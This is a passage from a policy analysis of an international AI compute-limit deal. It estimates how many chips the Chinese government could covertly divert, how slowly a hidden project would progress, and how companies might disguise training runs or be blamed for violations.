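Neither campaign tested whether the Chinese government would keep a promise of its own. *AI 2040*, which proposed the deal, also gives the most detailed estimate of how much computing power the government could hide. In one branch of its scenario, a covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, or 0.25 percent of the world's total of about 200 million.

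A reader's comment on *Additional research for Plan A*, a post by a member of the AI Futures Project, quotes the underlying analysis. If China began diverting chips a year before the deal and did it competently, the analysis gives an 80 percent chance that it could get between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States clear evidence of a violation. With 200 million H100-equivalents worldwide, that is 200,000 to 2.8 million, with a median of 1.5 million before allowing for the chance that someone discovers the project later. According to the post, team members had different intuitions and are still very uncertain.

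The authors think such a project would advance slowly because AI research depends heavily on compute. The legal projects together use about half of the scenario's 200 million H100-equivalents for AI research, and the covert project has 0.5 percent as much compute as that. *AI 2027* uses a rough rule that research slows in proportion to compute. By that rule, the covert project would take a year to make about two days' worth of the world's normal progress.

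The hidden team would not have to discover everything itself, however. *AI 2040* requires companies to publish their research, so a covert project could read about every new training method as soon as the legal developers did. *AI 2040* acknowledges this problem, and its plan has governments try to get most progress from more compute and discourage new algorithms, because a hidden team can copy ideas but not data centers.

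Published ideas would help both sides, so they would not by themselves let the covert project catch up. To make up for having 200 times less compute, it would need a 200-fold improvement from ideas it kept private. At the historical rate of threefold a year, that would take nearly five years. A single discovery can speed this up. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone brought about a sevenfold improvement.

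The same reader pointed out that a covert project could also use methods that the agreement bans. If everyone else had given up AI that keeps learning on the job, for example, the hidden team would be the only one using it. The covert project also might not need to catch up with the legal ones. If superintelligence required only a certain amount of compute, a slow project could still reach it while the legal projects stayed at the agreed limit.

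The proposed solution has a drawback. Giving legal projects more chips makes the hidden share smaller, but it also increases the number a government can seize if it breaks the deal openly. Tom Davidson of Forethought calls these extra chips "dry tinder". Scher and colleagues' cap would reduce this problem by limiting how much compute anyone may use for training, though it would leave existing chips in place.

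All of these numbers are for a hidden project run by the Chinese government, which could divert chips at Huawei's factories and instruct the police not to look. A company could do neither. If it bought 2,000 chips from smugglers, it would have 0.001 percent of the world's compute in 2029, 1/250 as much as the project in *AI 2040*.

A large company would do better to misuse the chips it had already declared than to hide others. Alibaba might have hundreds of thousands of declared chips in registered buildings and could try to disguise a training run as work for customers. The AI Futures Project's estimate of hidden chips doesn't cover that risk. Inspectors would have to catch such a run by monitoring what the chips were doing, whereas a government's secret site would more likely show up as missing chips in the factories' records.

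The government could also commission a hidden project from one of the companies. If inspectors then found 5,000 undeclared chips in a warehouse in Chengdu, Beijing could blame the company and arrest its managers. It would do the same if the company had acted alone, so foreigners would have trouble telling whether Beijing had failed to enforce the limits or had broken its promise. Beijing could not shift the blame so easily if China had a single state project.
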